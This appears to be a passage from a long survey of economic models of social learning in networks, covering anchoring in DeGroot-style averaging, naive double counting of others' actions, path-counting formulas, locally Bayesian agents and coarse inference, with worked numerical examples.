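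Their remedy is a rule that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen introduced to explain why disagreements last. In every round, an agent mixes the neighbours' average with its own first opinion, which gets a fixed weight m. Exact reasoners would have no reason to do this, because their current view already includes their first signal. But returning to the first opinion stops the drift, even if only one agent does it. The final views then reflect only that agent's signal and the errors, because the signals of agents with m = 0 drop out.

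For two people, the best weights can be calculated from Banerjee and Compte's formulas. Suppose the variance of each person's hearing error is 0.001, so that its standard deviation is about 3% of a signal's. If both people gave their first opinion a weight of 1%, their average squared error would be 5.4, compared with the 1.0 that each could get by ignoring the other. In equilibrium, each chooses a weight of about 12%, and the squared error is 0.53, close to the 0.50 that they would achieve with perfect hearing. The weight is roughly proportional to the cube root of the error's variance, so making the variance a thousand times smaller only reduces the weight to about a tenth.

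The two no longer reach a consensus. Anchoring, which they choose, contributes about four times as much to their disagreement as mishearing does directly. Yet both would do better by anchoring more. If they could agree on a common weight, they would choose about 22%, which lowers the squared error to 0.51. Each anchors too little because neither takes into account that anchoring more also gives the other a less contaminated and more independent report.

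People who anchor too little on their first opinions can still disagree. Banerjee and Compte consider two tightly knit groups joined by a single link, a rough picture of Republicans and Democrats in the United States. When people give their first opinions little weight, they agree closely within each group, but the two groups can end up far apart because each group's errors accumulate inside it. Disagreement within a group may be a sign that its members are still using their own evidence.

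The drift does more damage the longer people talk. In the two-person example, the error after ten rounds is 0.25, which does less damage than ignoring the other person. People who could stop after a few rounds would need no anchor, but to know when to stop, they would have to know how far information has travelled. The main advantage of averaging was that it didn't require this knowledge. Errors that vary randomly from round to round are less of a threat, because an agent can average them out by changing its view slowly.

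The same weakness appears when people report only which of two actions they prefer. Banerjee and Compte study agents with many neighbours and differing tastes who systematically misread one another's choices. Under a rule like DeGroot's, the long-run pattern of choices does not depend on the true state, but it does if agents keep giving some weight to their first signal.

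## Taking every action as independent evidence

People who use naive inference take each neighbour's action as a separate piece of evidence, so they become surer with every neighbour who agrees. This is the rule that took A's belief from 84.5% to 92.7% in the line of three. People who average instead give their neighbours weights that add up to one, so someone with twenty neighbours who agree becomes no surer than someone with two. Eyster and Rabin (2010) worked out what naive inference does to a long queue in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, and call it "best response trailing naive inference". Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021) call it quasi-Bayesian updating in *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*.

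### What naive people fail to think through

A naive person knows that others have private signals and respond to them sensibly, but overlooks that they too have been watching other people's choices. Eyster and Rabin attribute this to inattention: people do not think through what their predecessors learned from still earlier choices. They find it psychologically unlikely that a naive person believes nobody else pays attention to anybody.

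Both explanations lead to the same actions in the model, but experience would correct a false theory more easily than a failure to think about how others decided. Suppose signals are 70% accurate and a hundred diners in a row choose the same restaurant. If they had all chosen independently, the probability of this would be at most 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about one in three thousand trillion, whichever restaurant was better. Anyone who believed the choices were independent would have good reason to give up that belief. Eyster and Rabin (2009) concede in *Rational and Naive Herding* that their naive people see patterns that should utterly surprise them. The same run of choices would not surprise someone who never asks how the diners decided, so it would not correct their mistake.

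Naive people can still handle shared evidence correctly. If all the diners act only on a published review, a naive observer who has read it learns nothing more from the length of the queue. DeMarzo and colleagues' persuasion bias is a cruder error, because repetition itself persuades people.

In the queue of Ann, Bob and Carol, naive people make the same choices as exact reasoners but with very different confidence. After seeing 100 people in a row go to one restaurant, an exact reasoner infers two signals in its favour, while a naive person infers 100. The herd is then no longer fragile, because it would take 99 opposing public reports, instead of one, for a naive person's own signal to affect their choice again.

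### Doubling

Eyster and Rabin concentrate on a queue in which everyone sees all earlier actions and each action reveals the actor's log-odds. Exact reasoners lose nothing in this queue. The latest action already contains every earlier signal, so each person adds their own signal to it and ignores the rest. A naive person instead adds up all the earlier actions. If s₁ is the log-odds of the first person's private signal, s₂ the second's, and so on, the first four naive people have these log-odds:

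- Person 1: s₁
- Person 2: s₁ + s₂
- Person 3: 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃
- Person 4: 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄

Person 4 counts the first signal once from person 1's action, once from person 2's and twice from person 3's. Each later person doubles the count on all but the two newest signals, so person k counts the first signal 2^(k−2) times. (The introduction to the 2010 paper gives 2^(k−1), which does not fit its own count of four for the fourth person.)

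Person k's counts add up to 2^(k−1), and their squares add up to (4^(k−1) + 2)/3. The effective number of signals is therefore

3 × 4^(k−1) / (4^(k−1) + 2).

When each person in a queue takes every earlier action as independent evidence, the third person's belief is only as accurate as one based on 2.67 independent signals, properly weighed. The figure is 2.91 for the fourth person and never reaches 3, however long the queue. From the fourth person on, half of the total weight falls on the first signal, a quarter on the second and an eighth on the third. Yet the tenth person is, on average, as confident as someone who has seen 512 independent signals.

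Suppose every signal is as strong as one that is 70% accurate. The first two favour state 0, and all later ones favour state 1. After four signals the evidence is balanced, so the exact belief in state 1 is 50%, but the fourth naive person's belief is 3%. The fifth's is 0.1%, although three of the five signals favour state 1.

This example requires signals that can have any strength. If every signal were 70% accurate, nobody's private signal could justify a belief of 0.1%, and naive observers would see actions they thought impossible. Eyster and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that signals range from worthless to almost conclusive. When signals are more limited, they suggest that an observer would attribute a seemingly impossible action to the strongest possible signal.

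In their simulation, someone relying only on their own signal would lean towards the wrong state 25% of the time. By the tenth person, naive beliefs are above 95% or below 5% in 99.7% of runs. The tenth person is at least 95% sure of the wrong state in 11% of runs when people are naive, compared with 0.2% when they reason exactly. Naive people therefore still choose the right side more often than they would alone, but they underestimate how likely they are to be wrong.

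Exact inference cannot produce confident error on this scale. If the two states are equally likely at first, an exact reasoner's belief in the wrong state can reach 99% in at most one case in 99, whatever the network. This is because such a reasoner's 99% beliefs must be right 99 times for every time they are wrong.

Overconfidence can also make people worse off than if they had seen nobody. Suppose people name a number between 0 and 1 and lose the squared distance between it and the state. In the long run, naive people lose about 0.11 on average, less than the 0.25 they would lose by always naming 1/2. If the loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, naive people still lose about 0.11, but they would lose only 0.06 by always naming 1/2.

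If a long run of people in a naive queue are all between 90% and 99% sure of state 1, then state 0 is probably the true one. Each person treats every earlier action as independent evidence, so confidence in state 1 should have passed 99% almost at once. Only a steady stream of signals for state 0 could have kept it below that.

### Why the queue always becomes certain

Eyster and Rabin prove that naive beliefs always converge to certainty, with a positive chance of certainty in the wrong state. This holds for any signals in their model, even though some people receive very strong evidence for the truth. Each new person's action doubles the total log-odds of all the actions so far and adds one signal. An opposing signal can change the total's sign only if it is more than twice as strong as the total, which soon becomes very large. The chance of such a signal shrinks so fast that there may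 never be one. Even three people who take turns for ever, with a fresh signal each time, can end up certain of the wrong state.

The queue's fate depends on a single sum. Dividing the total by 2 for each person who has acted leaves a quantity that converges to

s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + …

If this sum is positive, the queue becomes certain of state 1, and if it is negative, of state 0. The proof therefore has to rule out a sum of exactly zero. Eyster and Rabin argued that the running sum could not converge to zero because it could equal zero only finitely often. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, points out that this does not follow, since a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... is never zero but still converges to it. In the corrected proof, the first signal has zero probability of exactly cancelling the rest of the sum, because it has a continuous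 distribution and is independent of the other signals. Eyster and Rabin's conclusion is unchanged.

Naive inference is harmless if each person sees only the one just ahead. Naive people then misunderstand how that person formed their belief, but they read the belief correctly, so each signal counts once. Eyster and Rabin (2008), in *Naive Herding*, show that signals are overcounted again when each person sees the last two people. The number of times a signal is counted then follows the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and grows by a factor of about 1.62 per person.

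If each signal counts r times as much as the next one, the view of someone late in the queue is as informative as (r + 1)/(r − 1) signals. That is 3 signals when people see everyone ahead of them, where r is 2, and 4.2 when they see only the last two people. So when people see the last two instead of only the last one, someone late in the queue goes from using every signal to using the equivalent of about four.

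### Imitating by subtraction

Exact reasoners avoid double counting by giving some actions negative weight. For example, if agent 4 in Dasaratha and He's four-agent network also sees agent 1, it subtracts agent 1's log-odds. Eyster and Rabin call this *anti-imitation* in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (2014).

Anti-imitation can lead an agent to a conclusion that nobody else has reached. Suppose agent 1 is 83% sure of state 1, and agents 2 and 3 are each 67% sure. Agents 2 and 3 each knew only agent 1's view and ended up less confident, so each must have had evidence for state 0. Agent 1's odds on state 1 are 5, and the evidence of agents 2 and 3 multiplies them by 2/5 each, giving 5 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 0.8. If agent 4 has no signal, it should therefore think state 1 only 44% likely, even though the other three all favour it. A naive agent 4 would multiply the three agents' odds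 together and reach 95%.

Eyster and Rabin (2013), a draft of the same paper, gives another example. Three people act in each round, after seeing what everyone did in earlier rounds. If all six people in the first two rounds are 60% sure of state 1, someone in the third round who has no signal and reasons exactly should be only 23% sure of it. A naive person in the same position would be 92% sure.

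The 2014 paper proves that exact reasoners must anti-imitate somebody in most natural arrangements other than a single-file queue, and that they imitate, on net, at most one person in any set of connected people. Its most general result is that, in a very broad class of settings, any rule by which people regularly imitate more than one person without anti-imitating others leads to a positive chance that people become confident in the wrong state.

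The errors can be quite small. The draft requires only that when some fixed number of the latest people all raise their log-odds by x, the next person's log-odds rise by more than x, by at least some fixed proportion. Suppose each person sees only the one ahead and exaggerates that person's log-odds by 10%. The count of each earlier signal then grows by a factor of 1.1 with each person, and the view of someone late in the queue is worth 21 signals. The queue can still become certain of the wrong state, but far less often than a fully naive one. The theorem shows that the risk does not disappear, but its size depends on how badly people overcount.

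The draft also describes a model of doctors who see which drugs earlier doctors used but not whether the patients recovered. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. A doctor who reasons exactly and adopts a drug because others use it should typically drop it after six failures, even if thirty followers have kept using it, because those followers were only imitating. A naive doctor treats thirty adoptions as thirty recoveries and would drop the drug only after more than 175 failures. If doctors see few patients each, naive doctors almost always stay with the first drug that seems to work. When only 5% of drugs are good, that drug is bad about 90% of the time.

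Eyster and Rabin's historical example is mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the sixteenth century to the early twentieth. They think its benefits are very unlikely to have outweighed its harms, but acknowledge that its effectiveness is still hard to judge. The example shows that such a mistake is plausible, but does not establish that naive inference caused it.

### Counting paths

In an arbitrary network, the amount of double counting depends on how many routes a signal can take. Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, give an exact formula for people who act once each, in order, with actions that reveal their log-odds. Let M be the table of links, in which the entry for i and j is 1 if person i sees person j and 0 otherwise. Then

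(everyone's log-odds) = (I − M)⁻¹ × (everyone's private log-odds),

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + M + M² + …, and the entries of each power count the paths with that number of steps. The series ends because nobody sees a later person. The weight of j's signal in i's view is therefore the number of paths of observation that lead from i to j.

In the four-agent network where agent 4 sees only agents 2 and 3, two paths lead from agent 4 to agent 1, so agent 1's signal counts twice. In the full queue, four paths lead from agent 4 to agent 1 (directly, through 2, through 3, and through 3 and then 2), so agent 1's signal counts four times, as found above.

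Dasaratha and He define a person's influence on a later one as the share of the later person's paths that end at the earlier person. They consider networks in which early people have some lasting effect on everyone who comes much later. With normally distributed signals, such a society learns, meaning that late actions are very likely to be close to the truth, if and only if each person's influence on later people shrinks to zero. Golub and Jackson's condition for averaging is similar but much easier to satisfy. Early people in a queue tend to have more influence because paths can run back to them through everyone who came later.

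Learning fails whenever everyone beyond some point sees at least two predecessors. Dasaratha and He also prove that learning fails with weighted links if the weights each person beyond some point gives to others add up to at least some fixed number greater than one. A link weight below one means the person underestimates how accurate the neighbour's signal is and so gives the neighbour's log-odds less weight.

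Learning is possible in between, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose people see the whole queue but weight each predecessor's log-odds by δ raised to the power of the distance between them. The society learns only if δ is exactly 1/2, which gives all predecessors' signals the same weight. If δ is 0.6, early signals dominate and a late person's view is only as informative as about 11 signals. If δ is 0.4, people forget the past too quickly and a late person's view is equivalent to about 6 signals.

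### Why density hurts

To study the number of links, Dasaratha and He give every link in a full queue the same weight q. This roughly represents a random network in which each person sees each predecessor with probability q. Consider the paths from person n − 1 back to some early person. Each gives rise to two paths from person n. One takes the same route but starts at n instead of n − 1, and the other first steps from n to n − 1, which multiplies its weight by q. The counts therefore grow by a factor of 1 + q with each person, and the effective number of signals tends to

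(q + 2)/q.

This is 3 if q is 1, 3.7 if q is 0.75, and 9 if q is 0.25. People in denser networks use less of the available evidence because the same early signals reach them by more routes.

These numbers give exact error rates for normally distributed signals. Suppose a signal has a mean of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, with a standard deviation of 2. One person alone chooses the wrong state when the random error exceeds half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 31% of the time. A late person's evidence is √((q + 2)/q) times as strong, so the chance of ending up certain of the wrong state is

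Φ(−½ × √((q + 2)/q)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this formula to several link weights.

| Link weight q | Effective number of signals | Chance of certainty in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete network) | 3 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 1% |

Exact reasoners would learn the truth in all four cases. Naive people do better with weaker links because they give others too little weight, which partly offsets their double counting. However, Eyster and Rabin argue that the weight people give their own evidence relative to others' matters less in the long run than the weight they give early signals relative to late ones.

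Weak links also leave people near the front worse off. If q is 0.01, a late person's view is eventually as informative as 201 signals, but everyone from the second person to the fifty-sixth does worse than in the complete network. If q is zero, nobody learns from anyone, and the error rate stays at 31%.

In large networks, density does not affect the accuracy of averaging, because extra links only divide the same total weight among more people. The prediction that sparse networks do better is therefore distinctive of naive inference by people who act one after another. Dasaratha and He have also tested this prediction in an experiment.

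### Groups that never agree

People often see more of their own community than of others. To represent this, Dasaratha and He put odd-numbered people in one group and even-numbered people in another, with stronger links inside each group than between them. As long as actions reveal beliefs, the two groups eventually agree. Most long paths cross between the groups many times, so people who act late in either group depend on the same early signals in nearly the same proportions.

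Segregation makes this agreement somewhat more accurate. If links within a group have weight 0.75 and links between groups have weight 0.25, a late person's view is as accurate as 5.4 signals. If all links have weight 0.5, it is as accurate as 5.0 signals, and the chance of becoming certain of the wrong state rises from 12.2% to 13.2%. Mixing the groups spreads early signals faster, and those signals then reach people again by more routes.

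When people can choose only between two actions, the groups may disagree for ever. Dasaratha and He prove that there is a positive chance that every odd-numbered person chooses 0 and every even-numbered person chooses 1. Suppose that people see each earlier member of their own group with probability 0.75 and each earlier member of the other group with probability 0.25. If the groups have split this way so far, person 101 sees on average 37 or 38 people from their own group who made one choice and 12 or 13 from the other group who made the opposite one. A naive person treats the difference as 25 extra independent signals in favour of their own group's choice. With the normally distributed signals above, only a private signal about twenty standard deviations from its average could outweigh them. The surplus keeps growing along the queue, so there is a real chance that nobody ever switches.

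People who reasoned exactly in the same random network would almost surely come to agree, by the theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues. A 2017 draft of Dasaratha and He's *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* shows that naive people also agree if one group can express degrees of confidence. A single action that expresses near-certainty can outweigh any number of plain choices, so the group limited to two actions ends up following the other.

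### Truths that a naive society cannot keep

All these failures depend on misleading early signals. *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin, 2015) shows that naive people may lose the truth even after thousands of independent early choices have revealed it. In the paper's model, each generation is large and sees only the choices of the generation before it. The first generation acts on its private signals. The second learns the true state from the first generation's choices and acts on that knowledge. The third wrongly assumes that people in the second acted only on their own signals, and infers whichever state best fits their choices under that assumption.

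One of their examples again concerns a new seed, which suits either high-salt or low-salt soil, but farmers do not know which. A farmer whose soil suits the seed gains by planting it, and any other farmer loses the same amount. Seventy per cent of farmers have high-salt soil. Half of all farmers have a private signal that is 80% accurate, and the rest stay with their old seed until they learn more.

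Suppose the seed really suits low-salt soil:

1. In the first generation, 19% of farmers plant the new seed. If it suited high-salt soil, 31% would, so the second generation correctly infers that it suits low-salt soil.
2. In the second generation, every farmer with low-salt soil plants it, which makes 30%.
3. The third generation expects 19% or 31%, because it assumes that everyone relied on private signals. Thirty per cent is much closer to 31%, so these farmers conclude that the seed suits high-salt soil. If the second generation had 1,000 farmers, they would think the odds in favour of this were about a million billion to one.
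4. All the farmers with high-salt soil now plant the seed, and all those with low-salt soil avoid it. Every farmer makes the wrong choice. The adoption rate of 70% is again closer to 31% than to 19%, so later generations never recover.

If the seed suits high-salt soil, the farmers learn this and remain right, so they end up with the same belief whatever the truth is. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call a state *abandoned* if beliefs can never settle on it, even when it is true. The problem here comes from farmers without private signals, who adopt the seed only because others have. If more than about 61% of farmers had private signals, the third generation would interpret the 30% correctly.

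Abandoned states must exist if everyone has the same preferences and there are more possible states than actions. The second generation is then nearly unanimous, and naive observers infer only one state from each unanimous choice. Suppose restaurant A is slightly better than restaurant B, so nearly everyone in the second generation goes to A. The third generation assumes that these people all reached the same conclusion independently, which would be most likely if A were excellent and B terrible. Under natural assumptions about the signals, naive people always end up believing that the popular option is as good as possible and that all the others are as bad as possible. They still choose the better restaurant, but they will queue too long or pay too much for it.

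With only two states, two actions and shared preferences, large generations of naive people always learn the truth, so this kind of failure does not appear in the simplest models. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin prove that naive people who act one at a time and see the whole queue can never settle on an abandoned state either. They also prove that every environment has at least one state that, when true, society believes again and again, though in some environments the belief never lasts.

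## Reasoning correctly about part of the picture

Naive people treat everyone they watch as if that person had never watched anybody, but many people are not that naive. If Ann tells Bob some news and he then seems convinced of it, she is unlikely to take his conviction as fresh evidence, because she knows he got the news from her. She might still count it twice if it came back to her through a stranger. Several economists have studied people like Ann, who reason well about the part of the situation they know and get the rest wrong or leave it out.

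### Learning from surprises

Li and Tan (2020), in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, assume that agents know their neighbours and which of those neighbours know one another, but nothing else about the network. People seem to know roughly this much in practice. Li and Tan cite a survey of a start-up with 36 employees, who were right about their colleagues' connections between 15% and 48% of the time. Each agent in the model takes its own neighbourhood for the whole network, and everyone knows that everyone does this. Otherwise the agents reason exactly and remember perfectly. They report their log-odds to their neighbours in every round and may also receive new signals.

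These assumptions turn exact inference into a short routine. In each round, an agent A does the following:

1. A predicts each neighbour's report from the earlier reports that both of them have seen.
2. A subtracts the prediction from the actual report. The difference is the surprise.
3. A takes the surprise for a new private signal, because A believes there is nobody else from whom the neighbour could have learned anything.
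4. A adds all the surprises, and its own newest signal, to its log-odds.

An agent who always predicted even odds would be back to adding up its neighbours' log-odds in every round, which causes double counting.

Suppose A, B and C all know one another and D knows only C. Let a, b, c and d be the log-odds of their private signals, which they receive at the start. In the first round, each agent reports its own signal. In the second, A and B report a + b + c, D reports c + d, and C, who hears everybody, reports a + b + c + d. A and B had expected a + b + c from C, so they add the difference, d. D had expected c + d from C, so it adds a + b. By the third round, everyone has counted each signal once. Nobody is surprised after that, since A knows that B heard the same report from C and so expects B's log-odds to rise by d. If A had instead added up the second-round reports, including its own,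 it would have reached 3a + 3b + 3c + d.

Li and Tan call a network a *social quilt* if any two people on the same loop know each other. Such a network is a tree of cliques, which are groups whose members all know one another. Lines, stars and networks where everyone sees everyone are all social quilts. On a social quilt, every locally Bayesian agent counts every signal once, as soon as it can reach them. On any other network, at least one agent makes a mistake for some sequence of signals. In the star of 100 agents, averaging leaves the group with a view as informative as 8.5 signals, while locally Bayesian agents all hold the full sum of 100 by the third round.

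### News that comes back

The routine fails when news can travel round a loop whose members don't all know one another. Suppose A, B, C and D form a circle, in that order, and each knows only the two agents beside it. Only A has a signal. The table shows how many times each agent has counted it.

| Round | A | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
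| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

C hears A's signal through both B and D and counts it twice, because C doesn't know that they have a friend in common. B expected C to count it once, so B treats the second copy as new information, and so does D. A then gets an extra copy from each of them. From then on, each agent gains two copies every four rounds. If A's signal is 70% accurate, everyone's belief should stay at 70%, but by the 21st round A has counted the signal 11 times and is 99.99% sure.

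With a single loop, the error is mostly overconfidence. The number of times agents count each signal grows at the same rate for all signals, so in the long run they give the signals nearly equal weight. Li and Tan prove that agents on such a network still learn the truth if signals keep arriving.

With two or more loops, the copies multiply. In Li and Tan's example, an agent sits at each corner of a cube and is linked to others along the edges. Each agent's first signal is wrong and all its later ones are right. In the second round, an agent's own two signals cancel, but it has also heard three wrong signals from its neighbours, so it reports a surplus of three for the wrong state. Each agent expected its neighbours to report a surplus of two, so it infers one more wrong signal from each of them, and these three outweigh its own new correct one. The surplus grows by two in every round and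 reaches 19 in the tenth. By then the group has received 72 correct signals and eight wrong ones, yet if signals are 70% accurate, every agent believes the wrong state is about ten million times as likely as the right one.

The cause is the same doubling as in Eyster and Rabin's queue. An agent who learns something from one neighbour surprises the other two neighbours with it, so the number of copies doubles in each round, and a signal ends up with twice the weight of one that arrives a round later. If each of the eight agents receives only one signal, the weights remain fairly even, so an agent's view is as informative as 7.2 of the eight signals. But if eight new signals arrive in every round for ever, an agent's final view is only as informative as about 21.6 of them, and with 70% accuracy the group has a 2% to 3% chance of becoming certain of the wrong state.

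Li and Tan were thinking of cases like the Somali community in Minnesota, where the share of children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella fell from 92% in 2004 to 43% in 2013, after a false claim that the vaccine causes autism. In their model, an official correction may arrive too late to outweigh the copies of the claim already in circulation. The model shows how a false belief could persist, but Li and Tan do not test it against other explanations.

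An extra link can cause a different mistake. If B and D in the circle of four also know each other, they see the whole network and count A's signal once. C, who still doesn't know A, counts it twice and expects B and D to learn from each other and count it twice too. When they don't, C concludes that each of them must have received a signal for the opposite state, and cancels both copies. In the next round, B and D again fail to report what C expects, and C puts the two copies back. If A's signal is 70% accurate, C's belief keeps swinging between 84.5% and 50% and never settles on 70%.

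A real person in C's place might begin to suspect that B and D had a common friend. Li and Tan's agents never do, because they believe that a signal of any strength could arrive in any round, so they can explain every report without revising their view of the network. Working out the network from the reports would be far harder, since even ten people can be connected in 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways.

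As a partial remedy, Li and Tan suggest that agents dismiss any signal that matches one they have already counted. This works on every network if all signals reach the same agent first, so an official with news to spread might do best to release it over time through one well-placed person. If signals start in several places, the remedy can backfire, because agents may dismiss an independent signal that happens to match an earlier one.

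### Rules without memory

Li and Tan's agents keep a record of every report. Mueller-Frank and Neri ask how much people could achieve with no record at all. Their agents each receive one signal, act on it, and then choose between two actions in every round, on a network where observation is mutual. They consider all rules that meet three conditions, or axioms:

- The *Markov property*: an agent's next action depends only on the actions in the latest round.
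- *Stationarity*: the rule is the same in every round.
- *Locality*: the rule uses only the latest actions of the agent and its neighbours, whatever the rest of the network looks like, and there is no neighbour whom it always ignores.

They also define learning strictly. By some fixed date, everyone must take the action that all the first-round actions together favour. This must happen on every connected network and for every possible pattern of first-round actions.

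Only a few situations allow this. Suppose a village well is equally likely to be clean or contaminated, and each villager tests it once. The test gives an alarm 20% of the time if the well is contaminated and 0.1% of the time if it is clean. An alarm multiplies the odds of contamination by 200, and a silent test multiplies them by about 0.8, so one alarm outweighs up to 23 silent tests. In a village of up to 24 people, everyone should therefore avoid the well if anyone's test gave an alarm. Villagers can achieve this with a simple rule, which is to avoid the well if they or any neighbour avoided it in the last round. The alarm then spreads to everyone by the shortest path. In a village of 25, one alarm and 24 silent tests no longer justify avoiding the well, but the rule still spreads the alarm if nobody sees the whole village.

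Mueller-Frank and Neri call this condition *Bayesian contagion*. It means that if even one agent chooses a particular action in the first round, that action is the best one for the whole group. They prove that no rule of this kind can learn without it. The proof begins with agents who see only one other person. When the two disagree, the agent's rule must pick one of the two actions, and learning requires all agents' rules to pick the same one, say 1. In a star network, each outer agent sees only the hub, so an outer agent who starts with 1 will stay with it whatever the hub does. The group can then never agree on 0, so it can learn only if 1 is the best action whenever an outer agent starts with it.

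Under Bayesian contagion, quasi-Bayesian updating is the only rule by which agents learn, as long as they treat everyone they see alike. Mueller-Frank and Neri present this as a reason to use the rule, but it is a narrow one. Naive inference works in the well example because people should respond to a second-hand alarm just as they would to a first-hand one, so it doesn't matter if they count the same alarm more than once.

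### A lone supporter in a ring

In the more usual case, where each side of the question has equally good signals, quasi-Bayesian updating amounts to following the local majority. Mueller-Frank and Neri prove that this fails on every network with a diameter above four. Their proof turns on two things that a successful rule must do:

- *Information diffusion*: an agent must give up an action that nobody else in its neighbourhood shares. Otherwise a lone agent who was wrong would stay wrong for ever.
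- *Information retention*: if the first-round actions favour 1, the actions in every later round must favour 1 too. Agents without memory have no other record of the evidence.

These two requirements can conflict. Suppose that eleven agents stand in a ring, and that each follows the majority among its own last action and those of its two neighbours. Going round the ring, their first actions are

0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0.

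Six agents chose 1 and five chose 0, so 1 is the better choice. But the agent in third place is the only one in its neighbourhood to choose 1, so it switches to 0. No other agent switches, then or later. The ring is left with five 1s and six 0s, so the agents' choices, which are the only record of the evidence, permanently favour the wrong action.

This ring has a diameter of five. On any network with a diameter of five or more, some pattern of first actions gives the better action only just enough support and leaves one of its supporters too far from the others to keep choosing it. Small, close-knit groups also cause failures on networks with smaller diameters. If every member of such a group has enough of its neighbours inside the group, and all members start with the same wrong action, they never change it, whatever outsiders do.

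The theorem rules out a guarantee of learning because the rule goes wrong for at least one pattern, but such patterns may be rare. On Kanoria and Tamuz's tree, which can be far wider than four steps, the local majority is almost always right by the fifth round. Mueller-Frank and Neri also contrast their theorem with 2014 work by Feldman and colleagues, who found that agents who take turns following the local majority are very likely to learn on large sparse networks.

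### Rules that follow a timetable

Mueller-Frank and Neri then relax their conditions, first by letting agents consider the whole network, including each neighbour's position in it. They find that this alone does not help. In a star, for example, the outer agents should copy the hub, which sees every first action. But a rule that never changes also makes them copy the hub's first action, and if that was wrong, the hub and the others swap actions, as they do under local majority.

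Agents in a star network can learn the best action if their rule changes over time. In the second round, the outer agents repeat their first actions while the hub switches to the best action. From the third round, the outer agents copy the hub's second-round action, and everyone is right.

This idea works on most networks. Mueller-Frank and Neri prove that a suitable timetable exists if a network of n agents contains a clique of at least ln n/ln 2 + 1 members, which is only 31 people in a network of a billion. The clique uses its members' actions to record how many people first chose 1. The actions of 31 members can form more than two billion patterns, enough to record any count up to a billion. The other agents relay their first actions towards the clique, which updates its count. When the count is complete, all the clique's members switch to the best action, which then spreads outwards.

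This does not contradict the theorems on the difficulty of exact inference, which concern agents who always choose what they think best and have to work out what one another's choices reveal. Here everyone follows a script, and the only calculation is counting. But the script is impractical, as Mueller-Frank and Neri acknowledge. A clique of the minimum size can add only one agent's first action to its count per round, so a billion people would need about a billion rounds. In most of those rounds people would not be choosing what they thought best, and each would have to know whose action to relay and when.

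### Knowing only the overall mix

Some people may know how others choose on the whole without understanding why any particular person made a choice. A traveller might know, for example, that most diners end up at the better restaurant, but not how any of them decided. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, sets out a general theory of such people. They group situations into classes and know the average behaviour in each class correctly, because the averages come from what people actually do. They then make the simplest assumption that fits this knowledge, which is that others behave in every situation within a class as they do on average. Jehiel argues that people in complex environments rarely see enough of any one situation to learn more.

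*Social Learning with Coarse Inference* (Guarino and Jehiel, 2013) applies the idea to a queue in which people see all the earlier actions. Each person knows only how the overall distribution of actions depends on the state. In the queue of Ann, Bob and Carol, signals are 70% accurate. Suppose people in such queues choose correctly 80% of the time. Bob knows this figure and so treats Ann's choice as 80% reliable, although she had only her own signal. He copies her whatever his own signal was, and so does everyone after him. The whole queue is then only as accurate as Ann, so the overall figure is 70%, not the supposed 80%.

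Any figure above 70% undermines itself in this way. A figure below 70% would make people rely on their own signals for longer, so the queue would be right more often than the figure implied. If people treat the two states alike, the only consistent outcome is that everyone copies Ann and the queue is right 70% of the time, as often as one person alone. Exact reasoners and naive people are both right 84.5% of the time in this queue.

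Bob goes wrong because he applies a figure that mostly describes followers to the one person who followed nobody. Jehiel notes that, in such reasoning generally, behaviour in common situations shapes what people expect in rare ones.

Guarino and Jehiel show that when people choose from a discrete set of actions, the inefficiency never disappears, even if signals can be arbitrarily strong. Exact reasoners would learn under those conditions. The example suggests why coarse reasoners do not. If nearly everyone chose correctly, coarse reasoners would treat a single choice as near proof and nearly always copy the first person, even when that person was wrong.

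People do better when they can choose from a continuous range of actions. They still put too much weight on early signals, but they eventually learn the state and choose the right action, whereas naive people in a similar queue may become certain of the wrong state. The difference is probably that people who know the overall mix know how often confident predecessors are wrong, and so can discount that confidence.

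### Using one feature of the evidence

People can also reason correctly about one aspect of the evidence and disregard the rest. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study messages that pass through a chain of people, as in the game of telephone. The first person receives a noisy signal of the state, 0 or 1. At each step the message may flip to its opposite, or the person may fail to pass it on, and people may repeat one kind of message more readily than the other. The learner at the end can use both the content of a message and whether it arrived. If people are more likely to repeat good news than bad, hearing nothing is evidence of bad news.

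Jackson and colleagues compare an exact reasoner with two limited learners, one who uses only a message's content and one who uses only whether a message arrives. They assume that 0s and 1s are equally likely to flip and that everyone knows the rates. After one step, the exact reasoner is at most 4/3 times as likely to be right as the better of the two limited learners. In the worst case, people always pass on a 1 but pass on a 0 only half the time, messages never flip, and state 1 is very slightly more likely at the outset. The exact reasoner then always knows the state, because a message can fail to arrive only in state 0. The content-only learner guesses 1 when nothing arrives, and the arrival-only learner guesses 1 whenever a message arrives, so each is right about 75% of the time.

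For longer chains, Jackson and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit of 3/2, and the advantage of exact reasoning disappears as the chain grows. With a single chain, this is partly because little information gets through. Unless people pass on every message, hardly anything arrives from a very long chain, so even the exact reasoner has to rely on the initial odds.

The comparison is more informative when the learner hears from many independent chains. The number of chains needed to learn the state grows exponentially with their length, at the same rate for the exact reasoner as for the better of the limited learners. The rates match because, in long chains, nearly all the information comes from either a message's arrival or its content. If people pass on both kinds of message equally often, arrival carries no information and only content matters. If messages also flip 10% of the time at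 each step, a message that arrives is right 90% of the time after one step, 55% after ten and 50.6% after twenty.

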